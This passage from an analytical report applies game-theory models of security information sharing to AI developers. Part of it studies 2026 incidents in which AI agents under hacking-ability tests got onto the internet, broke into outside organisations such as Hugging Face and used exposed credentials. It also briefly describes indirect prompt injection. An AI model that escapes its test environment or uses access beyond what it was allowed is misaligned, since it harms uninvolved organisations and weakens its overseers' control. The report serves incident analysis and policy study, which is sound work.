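A simplified version shows how much they would share. Suppose that the leakage cost is rθ₁², so that it depends only on what firm 1 itself shares. For a given level of investment, firm 1 then earns most when

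θ₁ = hdt₁/(4kr)

unless this is above 1, in which case it shares everything. Let d be 0.8, t₁ be 2 and r be 1. If h is half of k, firm 1 shares 20% of its information. If h is 90% of k, so that the products are closer substitutes, it shares 36%. Closer competition leads to more sharing because firms that compete fiercely on price gain more when that competition eases. If h is zero, the firms don't compete at all and share nothing.

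The formula also shows why sharing and investment are strategic complements in this model. When firm 2 shares more, demand for firm 1's product rises, and each improvement in firm 1's security earns more because it applies to more sales at a higher price. Firm 1 therefore invests more, which gives it more information worth sharing, so θ₁ rises too. Investment by firm 2 has the same effect, as long as it doesn't draw away too many of firm 1's customers. In Gordon and colleagues' model, by contrast, a firm that receives more information spends less on security.

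Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms never share everything, but this follows from their assumption that when both firms share everything, the last bit of sharing adds more to the leakage cost than it brings in. In the simplified version with h at half of k, a firm would share everything if r were 0.2 or less. Whether firms would ever share everything therefore depends on how well they can prevent leaks.

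Firms stop sharing altogether if d is negative, which might happen if news of one firm's problems also made customers wary of the other. By sharing, firm 1 would then reduce demand for its rival's product, push the rival's price down and still bear the leakage cost.

The firms under-share even when d is positive. Gal-Or and Ghose show that the firms share less than would maximise their joint profits, and that even this amount would be less than is best for society, because the firms ignore the benefit to customers. Unlike in the two-choice games in the last section, the firms share some information, but not enough. If one firm commits first, both share more, because the first knows that the second will follow.

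### Which model fits AI developers

Naghizadeh and Liu describe the models as differing in whether shared information substitutes for a firm's own security spending or complements it. In Gordon and colleagues' model, information from a partner replaces that spending. Gal-Or and Ghose's model has it adding to the value of the spending, because customers respond to it. Gal-Or and Ghose also give the effect on demand as the main reason their result differs.

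Their model therefore depends on customers caring whether a developer's rivals share information with it. There seems to be no published measurement of whether AI companies' customers do. Customers would also need to know how much each developer invests in security and how much of the resulting information it shares. A bank choosing between two AI models can find out that both developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but would have trouble finding out what either contributes. Customers might then reward developers just for joining, which would encourage them to join but share little information.

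Sharing security information could even discourage customers. If a developer reveals a jailbreak that works on every company's model, some customers may conclude that none is safe enough to use. A confidential warning avoids this, but customers can't reward the developer for a warning they don't know about.

Frontier developers are few and large, and many customers could switch from one developer's product to another's. Gal-Or and Ghose's model predicts more sharing under all three conditions, but it assumes that sharing doesn't reduce a rival's cost of serving each customer. When Gal-Or and Ghose relax this assumption, a firm that shares helps its rival cut prices, so it has less reason to share. If this effect is large enough, more sharing by one firm leads the other to share less, which is the free riding in Gordon and colleagues' model.

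AI companies have some safety costs that grow with sales. For example, a filter that checks every request to a chatbot costs more to run as requests increase. A developer that gave its rivals a cheaper filter could help them undercut it, whereas a warning about a single jailbreak would have little effect on their prices.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes a similar assumption about companies that build products on someone else's model. One provider supplies a model to several competing firms, and the cost of accidents grows with how much each firm uses it. An accident might be a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the provider may invest too little because it isn't paid for all the benefit it creates. Tsoy's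 analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks.

Tsoy doesn't study sharing, but the profit formula suggests that a firm would lose profit by sharing knowledge that lowers its rival's costs. Suppose two firms each have costs of 0.5 per unit, on a scale where no customer would pay more than 1, and the provider's fees stay fixed. If one firm shares safety knowledge that reduces the other's cost to 0.4, the sharer loses about 13% of its profit when their products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale of 0 to 1) and 30% when they are very similar (0.9). Closer competition therefore discourages sharing in this model, but encourages it in Gal-Or and Ghose's main model. Competing deployers probably have more reason to withhold safety methods from one another than to withhold reports of faults from the provider, which can repair the model for all of them.

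A rival's accident can also help or harm a firm directly. *Shall we collaborate?* (Garrido-Pelaz, González-Manzano and Pastrana, 2016) describes a model by Khouzani and colleagues that separates three kinds of loss from an exploited flaw: the attacked firm's direct loss, the loss to every firm because the market shrinks, and the loss of customers to competitors, who gain from it. A chatbot that leaks one company's records may send customers to another developer, so a developer has less reason to prevent a rival's ordinary failures than to prevent a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. Gordon and colleagues leave these effects out by assuming that a firm's losses don't depend on whether its rival suffers a breach.

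Gordon and colleagues assume that shared information replaces security spending, which suits some kinds of information better than others. A developer that receives a repository of jailbreaks can do less testing of its own. But a developer that learns that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal model weights will probably spend more on security, because the danger is greater than it thought. The firms in Gordon and colleagues' model can't react this way, because they already know how likely a breach is at each level of spending. According to Naghizadeh and Liu, Gordon and other co-authors argued in 2015 that shared information can increase investment by reducing a firm's uncertainty about whether a security measure is worth buying.

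Gordon and colleagues' model with a leakage cost describes AI developers better than Gal-Or and Ghose's when they exchange jailbreaks and test data confidentially, because the information saves the recipient work and customers can't see who supplied it. Gal-Or and Ghose's model may be more relevant to safety work that developers share openly, since customers can at least find out about it. Neither model fits warnings about attackers well. The sender of a warning could gain if the recipient spends more in response and shares the results.

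### Larger groups

Both models have only two firms, but Naghizadeh and Liu extend the prisoner's dilemma to N firms. In their simplest example, each firm gains G from every other firm that shares and loses L if it shares itself, so it saves L by withholding, whatever the others do. If all of them share, each gets (N − 1)G − L, which is better than if none share when G is greater than L/(N − 1). With L at 10, G must be more than 2 in a group of 6, but only more than 0.1 in a group of 101. As the group grows, each firm gains more from an agreement to share, but it would still save L by breaking the agreement.

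Naghizadeh and Liu also consider overlapping information, such as reports from deployers that have all noticed the same fault. Each new report then adds less than the one before, and a late one may harm its sender more than it helps everyone else.

Larger groups also make the shortfall in spending worse. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, examines systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. When the members are identical, their total effort stays the same however many of them there are, although the best total for the group keeps rising. The same is true of the illustrative case from earlier in this section if all the firms share everything, there is no leakage cost and they divide the spending equally:

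| Number of firms | Total spending they choose | Best total for the group | Each firm's cost under their own choices | Each firm's cost at the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 13.1 | 14.5 | 13.6 |
| 6 | 9 | 23.5 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 9 | 99 | 10.1 | 2.0 |

Each firm's cost still falls from 14.5 to 10.1 in a larger group. But a hundred firms that planned together could reduce that cost to 2.0 and lower each firm's probability of a breach from 10% to 1%.

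When members differ, Varian finds that the one with the most to gain relative to its costs makes all the effort and the rest free ride. Suppose a breach would cost one large developer 400 and each of the other firms 100. The developer wants total spending of 19 and the others want only 9, so the developer spends 19 and they spend nothing. If sharing has any leakage cost, the developer is better off keeping its results to itself, because it gets nothing from the others in return.

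Leaks also become more likely as more firms receive the information. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 5 recipients and 63% with 100. L would then rise with the size of the group instead of staying fixed. Gal-Or and Ghose likewise expect firms to have more reason to invest and share when they have fewer competitors.

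A firm can share security information with some organisations and not others. In simulations by Garrido-Pelaz and colleagues, each organisation follows a policy about whom to tell, such as sharing only with the organisations it directly depends on, and sharing costs less with partners it trusts. A frontier developer with such a policy might warn its cloud provider and a few other developers. This would limit both leaks and free riding, but the thousands of smaller firms that use its models would find out last.

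## How one organisation's cyber weakness exposes the others

A breach at one firm can spread and directly damage others, a possibility the models in the last section exclude. An attacker who gets into one computer on a network can often reach the rest, including those whose owners took every precaution. Economists call it interdependent security when one organisation's risk of harm depends on the precautions of others.

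*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) introduced the idea with the example of airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 started in Malta, in a bag that nobody inspected when it changed planes at Frankfurt and Heathrow. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

### A model with two firms

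Suppose two identical firms must each decide whether to pay for protection without knowing what the other will do. A breach would cost a firm 1,000. Protection costs 190 and reduces a firm's chance of a direct breach from 20% to zero. But an unprotected firm also has a 10% chance of passing a breach on to the other firm, whose own protection would not stop it.

If both firms protect themselves, each pays 190. If only one does, it pays 190 and still has an expected loss of 100 from the other firm's weakness, while the unprotected firm has an expected loss of 200. If neither does, each has an expected loss of 200 from a direct breach. In the 80% of cases without a direct breach, each firm also has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 through the other, which raises its total expected loss to 280.

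| A firm's expected cost when | the other firm protects itself | the other firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| it protects itself | 190 | 290 |
| it doesn't | 200 | 280 |

If the other firm protects itself, buying protection prevents an expected loss of 200, so it is worth buying at any price below 200. If the other firm doesn't, protection reduces a firm's expected loss from 280 to 100, so it is worth no more than 180. At a price of 190, each firm therefore wants to protect itself only if the other does. It is a Nash equilibrium for both firms to buy protection and also for neither to, but each firm pays 190 in the first case and has an expected loss of 280 in the second.

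This game is a stag hunt, and two firms that both stay unprotected are in a coordination failure in the strict sense. With these numbers, a firm gains 10 by matching the other's choice, whichever it is, so it should protect itself if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Kunreuther and Heal's own example uses a price of 185 and has the same two equilibria.

When protection costs less than 180, buying it is the dominant strategy. Between 200 and 280, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each saves money by staying unprotected even though both would be better off if both paid. A subsidy that brings the price below 180 removes the bad equilibrium, in which neither firm pays. This takes slightly more than 10 at a price of 190 and more than 60 at a price of 240.

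The bad equilibrium depends on the assumption that a second breach does no further damage. Kunreuther and Heal had in mind catastrophes such as the bombing of a plane, which can destroy the same plane only once. If a second breach cost another 1,000, protection would be worth 200 to each firm whatever it expected the other to do, so both would buy it at 190. The model therefore suits a disaster that would ruin a firm better than it suits leaks of customer records, where each new leak can add to the harm.

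### Larger networks

Adding more airlines hardly changes the result, because a dangerous bag can end up on only one plane. But an intruder in a computer network can spread from one machine to all the others, so each unprotected member adds to everyone's risk. With the same probabilities, protection is worth 180 to a firm with one unprotected partner, about 77 to a firm with nine and about 1 to a firm with 49. If ten firms stay unprotected, each has an expected cost of about 690, although they could all be safe for 190 each.

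A group can also tip from one equilibrium to the other. Suppose that protection costs each firm 150 in a network of ten. If six firms buy it, protection is worth only about 146 to each of the other four, so they don't buy it. If a seventh firm buys protection, it becomes worth 162 to each of the remaining three, so they all buy it too. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives the conditions for tipping among firms that differ from one another.

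Kunreuther and Heal assume that every firm knows the risks. When firms have to learn about the risks from each other, a firm has more reason to protect itself if it finds out that its partners are well protected, and less if it finds out that they are not. A warning can avoid this problem if it is specific enough to tell the firm how to stop a breach from spreading to it. The firm's own protection is then worth 200 again, so it will pay 190 for it even if its partner does nothing.

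### How weaknesses spread among AI organisations

Firms that share a supplier are exposed to the same mistakes. Irregular, the evaluator whose staff helped to write *AI Security Priorities*, tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In 2026 an error in its test environment allowed models from all four to attack real organisations. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the main problem to a single test scenario used with several customers. But a shared supplier can also make the repair easier. Irregular disabled that test, which removed the danger for all the customers that used it.

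A developer and its evaluator may also each rely on the other to check the arrangements. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and refuse those from airlines that don't. AI developers could similarly agree not to use an evaluator until someone has checked its test environment.

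Some attacks may transfer from one company's model to another's. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. SecurityWeek notes that security companies regularly demonstrate such attacks against Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The products therefore share a type of weakness, though the same hidden instructions may not work on all of them. A warning from one company is more useful to its rivals if the same instructions often work across products. However, a warning doesn't guarantee a repair. SecurityWeek also mentions findings that remained unpatched after researchers reported them to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 and early 2026.

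AI developers also use much of the same ordinary software as other companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported flaws in Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores and distributes software packages. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the release notes for a new version list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Like other users of the affected versions, OpenAI depended on JFrog to repair them, so it had a strong reason to tell JFrog. In the notation of the sharing game, s was probably greater than c.

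AI can also leave less time to repair a flaw before somebody exploits it. Fortune (2026) reported in May that attackers had used an AI model to find an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google warned the affected company and law enforcement, and disrupted the operation before it did any damage. Defenders may not always have time to do this. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. A warning delayed for a day by a company's legal review would have come too late to prevent the theft.

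Gekker and colleagues point out that distribution, integration, organisational capacity and cost can delay a fix even after somebody has written it. More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that there was only "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and asked governments to share intelligence, among other things (The Korea Times, *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*).

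### The test incidents of 2026

Before releasing a model, developers often test its hacking ability by having it attack a simulated target. The model runs as an agent, meaning it can carry out a long series of actions on its own. In 2026, agents from four developers attacked real organisations' systems during such tests.

The best documented case involves Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed chronology.

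Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three cases. In the worst, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Griffin and Metz report Meta's case in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026) also describes a second OpenAI case, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. The table gives the dates for these cases and for the three at Google.

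| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected organisations were told | When the public was told | Irregular's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Warning signs from late May; connection to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | No |
| OpenAI and an unnamed organisation | No date given | By late July, according to Irregular | No date given | 4 August | Yes |
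| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but one had still not been reached on 30 July | 30 July | Yes |
| Meta and one organisation | No date given | By late July, according to Irregular | No date given | 5 August | Yes |
| Google and three organisations | May | By late July, according to Irregular | July, according to Irregular | 18 September | Yes |

Three of the dates in the third column come from Irregular's statement to Sabin that it notified all the relevant developers in late July. BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* reports that Irregular said it had also informed the organisations that Google's Gemini model broke into.

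### Not knowing

Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face whose agents had broken in. But OpenAI says it discovered the connection on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and told Hugging Face the same day. If this is right, almost all of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing about the connection. The chronology is OpenAI's own, although the company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

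Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible either. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

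On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that it had found signs of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and the connection became much clearer when they compared it. The bonus for mutual sharing in the stag hunt came from this situation.

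OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent gain internet access that the rules of its test didn't allow.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on duty traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, a second alert led OpenAI to take the compromised system offline. It made repairs, told JFrog about a flaw on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July.

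OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of what the agents had been doing. This failure to pass on information happened within one company, so fear of helping a rival can't explain it. A sharing agreement between developers wouldn't have solved the problem, because a company can't warn others about a danger it hasn't recognised.

OpenAI knew enough in late May to be able to warn other developers that an agent had got onto the internet during a test. The incident was close to a near miss, a category that the Frontier Model Forum would mostly leave developers to share voluntarily. Both OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Forum, yet Anthropic began to look for similar cases only after OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July. Either no private warning reached Anthropic before then, or one did and Anthropic didn't search in response.

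Anthropic's own delay was also due to not knowing about the problem. Its earliest incident was in April, but it says neither it nor Irregular knew until July. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything either. Such incidents are hard to find because a test of hacking ability is full of activity that looks like an attack, and because they are rare. Only 6 of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed were involved.

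Once Anthropic started looking, it found all three incidents in two days. It notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. OpenAI's announcement therefore led Anthropic to its incidents within three days, and Anthropic's discovery probably led to those at Meta and Google soon afterwards. This is good evidence that b, in the notation of the sharing game, can be large, because a report of one company's failure helped its competitors find their own.

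### Not telling

Google, by contrast, seems to have told the organisations that had to act while keeping the incidents from everyone else. If Irregular's dates are right, Google knew by late July and the affected organisations heard the same month, but the public found out roughly seven weeks later. Google confirmed the incidents only when the Wall Street Journal reported them. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google said it had notified authorities, though not when.

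Meta also confirmed its incident after a press report, which The Information had published earlier the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. If Irregular told Meta after hearing from Anthropic on 27 July, Meta had known for about a week at most, and it said it was still investigating. A delay this short may simply be the time a company needs to establish the facts.

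Irregular was in the best position to see that the cases were connected, but according to its post, it waited to publish its report until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. Google had apparently not commented by then, since The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the developers that had disclosed incidents. A reader of Irregular's post would have had no reason to suspect that a fourth developer was involved.

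The Record also reports that Irregular gave neither dates nor a total number of incidents. Irregular argued that the later disclosures weren't materially separate, because they had the same underlying cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. His objection is strong, because Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different test scenarios, whereas Irregular attributes the problem to one.

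Britain's AI Security Institute was more open about unsanctioned activity in its own tests. The Record notes that it named the models, gave the number of incidents and the times of detection, and promised an independent review. A public body has no customers to lose, so its leakage cost is presumably lower than Irregular's.

### What an earlier warning could have prevented

OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by acting on its own warning signs. OpenAI accepts in its report that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* presents this as the main lesson. But an earlier response would also have had to be the right one, since the repairs of 5 and 6 July didn't stop the agents, which exploited a different flaw two days later. Suspending the tests would have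 been more effective than fixing one flaw at a time.

A specific warning would have been far more useful to Hugging Face than a general one that AI agents might attack. OpenAI's report shows that agents had already used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users in May, in unrelated tests. If OpenAI had noticed this at the time and told Hugging Face, the company could have searched for other exposed credentials and cancelled them.

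A warning from OpenAI to other developers in late May would have come too late to prevent Anthropic's earliest incidents, and probably some or all of Google's. It could still have led both companies to find the problem up to eight weeks sooner, before some of the later incidents. This assumes they would have taken it as seriously as the news from July, though an agent that gets onto the internet without doing any known harm is less alarming than one that breaks into a well-known company.

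A warning about the first incident in April would have been the most useful, because Irregular could then have corrected its test environment before Google's model was tested there in May. But nobody knew about that incident, so nobody could have shared it. Only better monitoring or a check of the environment would have helped. As in the problem Kunreuther and Heal describe, Anthropic or Irregular would have borne the cost of either, while much of the benefit would have gone to others.

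An earlier announcement by Google could hardly have prevented any of the incidents in the table. All of them had already happened by the time Google knew, except perhaps Meta's and OpenAI's second case, for which no dates are available. Irregular has also said that it resolved the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. But Google's seven weeks of silence left customers, lawmakers and other evaluators underestimating how many developers had lost control of a test.

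The organisations the agents broke into don't fit the two-firm model very well. In that model, each firm can pass a breach to the other, so each has something to offer in return for the other's precautions. Here the danger ran only from the developers to outsiders, who had no part in the tests and no say in how they were run. The two that Anthropic reached had seen nothing wrong, so they might never have found out if Anthropic had kept quiet.

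## Trust, repeated dealings and withholding that nobody sees

Developers deal with one another repeatedly, so a company that withholds information today may get less from its rivals later. This can make sharing worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the rivals are likely enough to find out. By contrast, the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 had little to offer the developers in return for a warning.

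### Trust and incentives

Trust is the probability that one party assigns to the other cooperating, written as p in the earlier games. An incentive is a difference in payoffs. A company may withhold information even from a rival it trusts completely, as in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, and may share with a rival it distrusts if sharing is the dominant strategy. But incentives can produce trust. If company A learns that company B would lose money by withholding, A has good reason to expect B to share, whatever it thinks of B's character.

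### The threat of ending cooperation

Suppose two firms decide every month, with no fixed end, whether to share information. Each shares until one catches the other withholding, and from then on both withhold. Game theorists call this policy a grim trigger.

The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next month. It lies between 0 and 1 and is lower if the firm is impatient or the relationship might end. The chance that a firm notices when the other withholds information is q.

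A firm that withholds once gains T − R, the temptation payoff minus the reward for mutual sharing. If the other firm notices, the first loses R − P in every later month, where P is the payoff when both withhold. Since δ + δ² + δ³ and so on add up to δ/(1 − δ), sharing is worthwhile if q(R − P)δ/(1 − δ) is at least T − R. This is the same as:

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

In the earlier cost table with a leakage cost of 2, a firm paid 10 if only the other firm shared, 16.5 if both shared and 19 if neither did. A firm that withholds once therefore saves 6.5 but risks paying 2.5 more in every later month.

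| Chance that the other firm notices | Lowest δ that sustains sharing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.84 |
| 25% | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.98 |

If firms discount the future only because their dealings might end, a δ of 0.91 means the dealings have at most a 9% chance of ending each month.

Repetition also makes trust matter again. Suppose withholding is always noticed, δ is 0.75, and each firm chooses between the grim trigger and always withholding. The table gives a firm's average monthly cost, with later months counting for less.

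| A firm's average cost when | the other uses the grim trigger | the other always withholds |
|---|---|---|
| it uses the grim trigger | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| it always withholds | 16.75 | 19 |

This is a stag hunt. A firm should start by sharing only if it thinks the other firm is more than two thirds likely to share too. When δ is 0.9, a probability above 11% is enough. A longer future therefore strengthens the incentive to share and reduces the trust a firm needs before it starts.

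A developer that expects to win a decisive lead has less to fear from losing its rivals' cooperation. Suppose δ would otherwise be 0.95, but each month there is a 10% chance that one company gets so far ahead that past sharing no longer affects anyone's payoff. The effective δ is then 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. That is high enough to sustain sharing if the firms always notice withholding, but not if they notice it only a quarter of the time. If developers think such a lead becomes more likely as AI improves, sharing may break down when warnings matter most.

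A known end date undermines cooperation even more. Nothing deters the firms from withholding in the final month, so they would withhold then anyway and cannot use it as a threat to deter withholding the month before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the threat cannot sustain sharing in any of them.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

A company that shares no information may have found nothing, or it may be hiding something. It may also have failed to understand its own evidence, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

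Even if others eventually discover the withholding, the delay weakens the threat. The public didn't learn of Google's incidents for about seven weeks. If a firm could withhold for four months before anyone noticed, δ would have to be at least 0.92, even if discovery were certain.

Firms can also make mistakes in the other direction. If f is the chance each month that a firm wrongly concludes that the other has withheld something, the condition for sharing becomes:

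δ(q − f)(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ(1 − f))(T − R)

With q at 25%, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the lowest δ from 0.91 to 0.97. Honest firms then have less to gain from the arrangement, because it may soon collapse by accident. They could punish each other for a few months instead of forever, but this would also weaken the deterrent against withholding.

Vague terms make both problems worse. If an agreement requires members to share "relevant" information "promptly", a member can withhold a warning and claim that it complied, while a member that interpreted the terms in good faith may appear to have cheated. Members would have less to dispute if the agreement gave them seven days to share any jailbreak after confirming that it works on another member's model.

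### NGSS and CERT

A dispute of this kind caused the January 2003 break between the reporting centre CERT and Next Generation Security Software (NGSS), a British company with 11 employees. NGSS had told CERT and the software's vendor about six vulnerabilities at the same time. Two government agencies contacted the vendor about the flaws before it had released a patch, according to OODA Loop (2003).

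*Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT*, a news report from the time, explains that CERT gave early warnings to its sponsors and to members of the Internet Security Alliance, which charged $25,000 for full membership. Mark Litchfield, a co-founder of NGSS, accused CERT of profiting from his company's unpaid work. He also argued that nobody else should receive such information before a fix was available.

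Jeffrey Carpenter, CERT's manager, replied that the centre had published its policy more than two years earlier. The policy allowed CERT to give early warnings to anyone who could contribute to the solution and had a "trusted relationship" with the centre. Carpenter denied that CERT was trying to make money, and said that people who run exposed systems sometimes need to hear of a flaw before others do.

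On this account, CERT broke no promise, but NGSS hadn't expected what CERT did and found out only because the software company mentioned it. NGSS offered to continue under a non-disclosure agreement, but Litchfield said CERT refused because its sponsors wouldn't allow it to sign one. If the two had discussed such an agreement at the start, they would have discovered their disagreement before NGSS handed anything over.

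NGSS then stopped sharing with CERT, as the grim trigger prescribes, though Litchfield said it was still open to resuming. NGSS had 28 advisories waiting for fixes, and CERT knew about only six of them. NGSS could still publish its findings itself, but CERT's mailing list reached more people, so the punishment also affected system administrators who had no part in the dispute.

### Who shares in practice

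In the repeated-game model, people share more if they expect something in return. Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) tested this in *To share or not to share* by surveying the 424 members of MELANI-net, Switzerland's national ISAC, of whom 262 answered in late 2017. The members were senior managers responsible for cybersecurity at public bodies and private operators of critical infrastructure. They had passed background checks, and no law obliged them to share.

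The survey measured the frequency and intensity of sharing. For frequency, members rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, five statements about how often they shared their own knowledge, experience or documents. The average was 2.68, slightly below the neutral midpoint. For intensity, they estimated how often they commented on information others had posted, from never to every time. A comment was usually the first step towards a private meeting where the two members shared details.

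| What a member reported | Frequency | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Expects help and answers from others in return | Higher | Higher |
| Expects money or job security in return | Higher | No significant difference |
| Considers colleagues' knowledge reliable and useful | Higher | No significant difference |
| Finds sharing slow or laborious | Lower | Lower |
| Expects a better reputation | No significant difference | No significant difference |

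Members scored about 0.3 points higher on frequency for each extra point on the five-point trust scale. But "trust" in this study means confidence that colleagues' knowledge is good. The researchers dropped a statement that colleagues would not take advantage of shared information, because it didn't fit the rest of the scale statistically. The result is therefore weak evidence about trust in the sense of p.

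The questions about help in return come closer to measuring p, and the answers fit the repeated game fairly well. Trust in colleagues' knowledge didn't significantly weaken the link between sharing and expecting help in return, so there is no sign that this trust replaced the need for something in return.

The survey can't establish whether sharing or the expectation of help came first, because members who share a lot may receive more help and come to expect it. The answers are also self-reported, and the main analysis includes only the 188 members who answered enough of the questions. These managers could decide for themselves whom to meet and what to reveal. An engineer at an AI company who needs a lawyer's approval has less freedom, which probably makes sharing more work.

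### Audits and cross-testing

Firms can raise q by making their conduct easier to check. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. They want developers to be able to verify that their competitors follow best practices. Their proposals include third-party audits and audit trails, which record important steps in how a company develops and uses a system. They accept that some important claims can't be verified.

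A company's claim that it has shared everything important is hard to verify, because an auditor would have to find what it left out. It would be easier to check a claim that the company sent its partners every jailbreak its staff rated as severe. The auditor could compare the company's list of jailbreaks with what the partners received, though this wouldn't reveal a flaw that staff had left off the list or rated too low.

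Developers can also test one another's products. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted jailbreaks well. Anthropic said that comparing findings is useful because no single team can explore every productive idea for a test.

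Cross-testing lets each company find flaws that its rival hasn't admitted and see whether the rival has done its share of the work. But testing a released model doesn't reveal a break-in at the rival's offices or a worrying result from a model the rival hasn't released.

An evaluator shared by several developers can examine some of this private information without passing it to competitors. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This arrangement reduces the risk of leaks, but rivals have to trust METR's account of what it found.

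### The pledges on embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he wanted them to check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Sam Altman quickly promised OpenAI would do the same.

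In a stag hunt, a company that moves first gives its rival the assurance it needs to cooperate, but in a one-round prisoner's dilemma the rival does better to make the same promise and then do less than it promised. Altman's promise is consistent with either game, because a company gives up little until it has to keep its promise.

A first mover may also change its rivals' payoffs. In a later essay, quoted by the AI blogger Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Other companies, he says, then "become much more interested" in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may exaggerate because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The method also works only for practices that candidates know about, so it gives companies more reason to announce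 evaluators than to send rivals a confidential warning.

### What has become of the pledges

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that could lose that business has a reason to withhold what it finds.

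METR's position at Anthropic is stronger. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, taken from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, with Apollo's at OpenAI, taken mostly from Apollo's own statements.

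| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | OpenAI approves a list of staff, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
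| Publication | Anthropic can't block it, but can ask for removals in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask for removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Statements by staff | No special rule reported | Apollo can publish them only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo establishes the facts independently |

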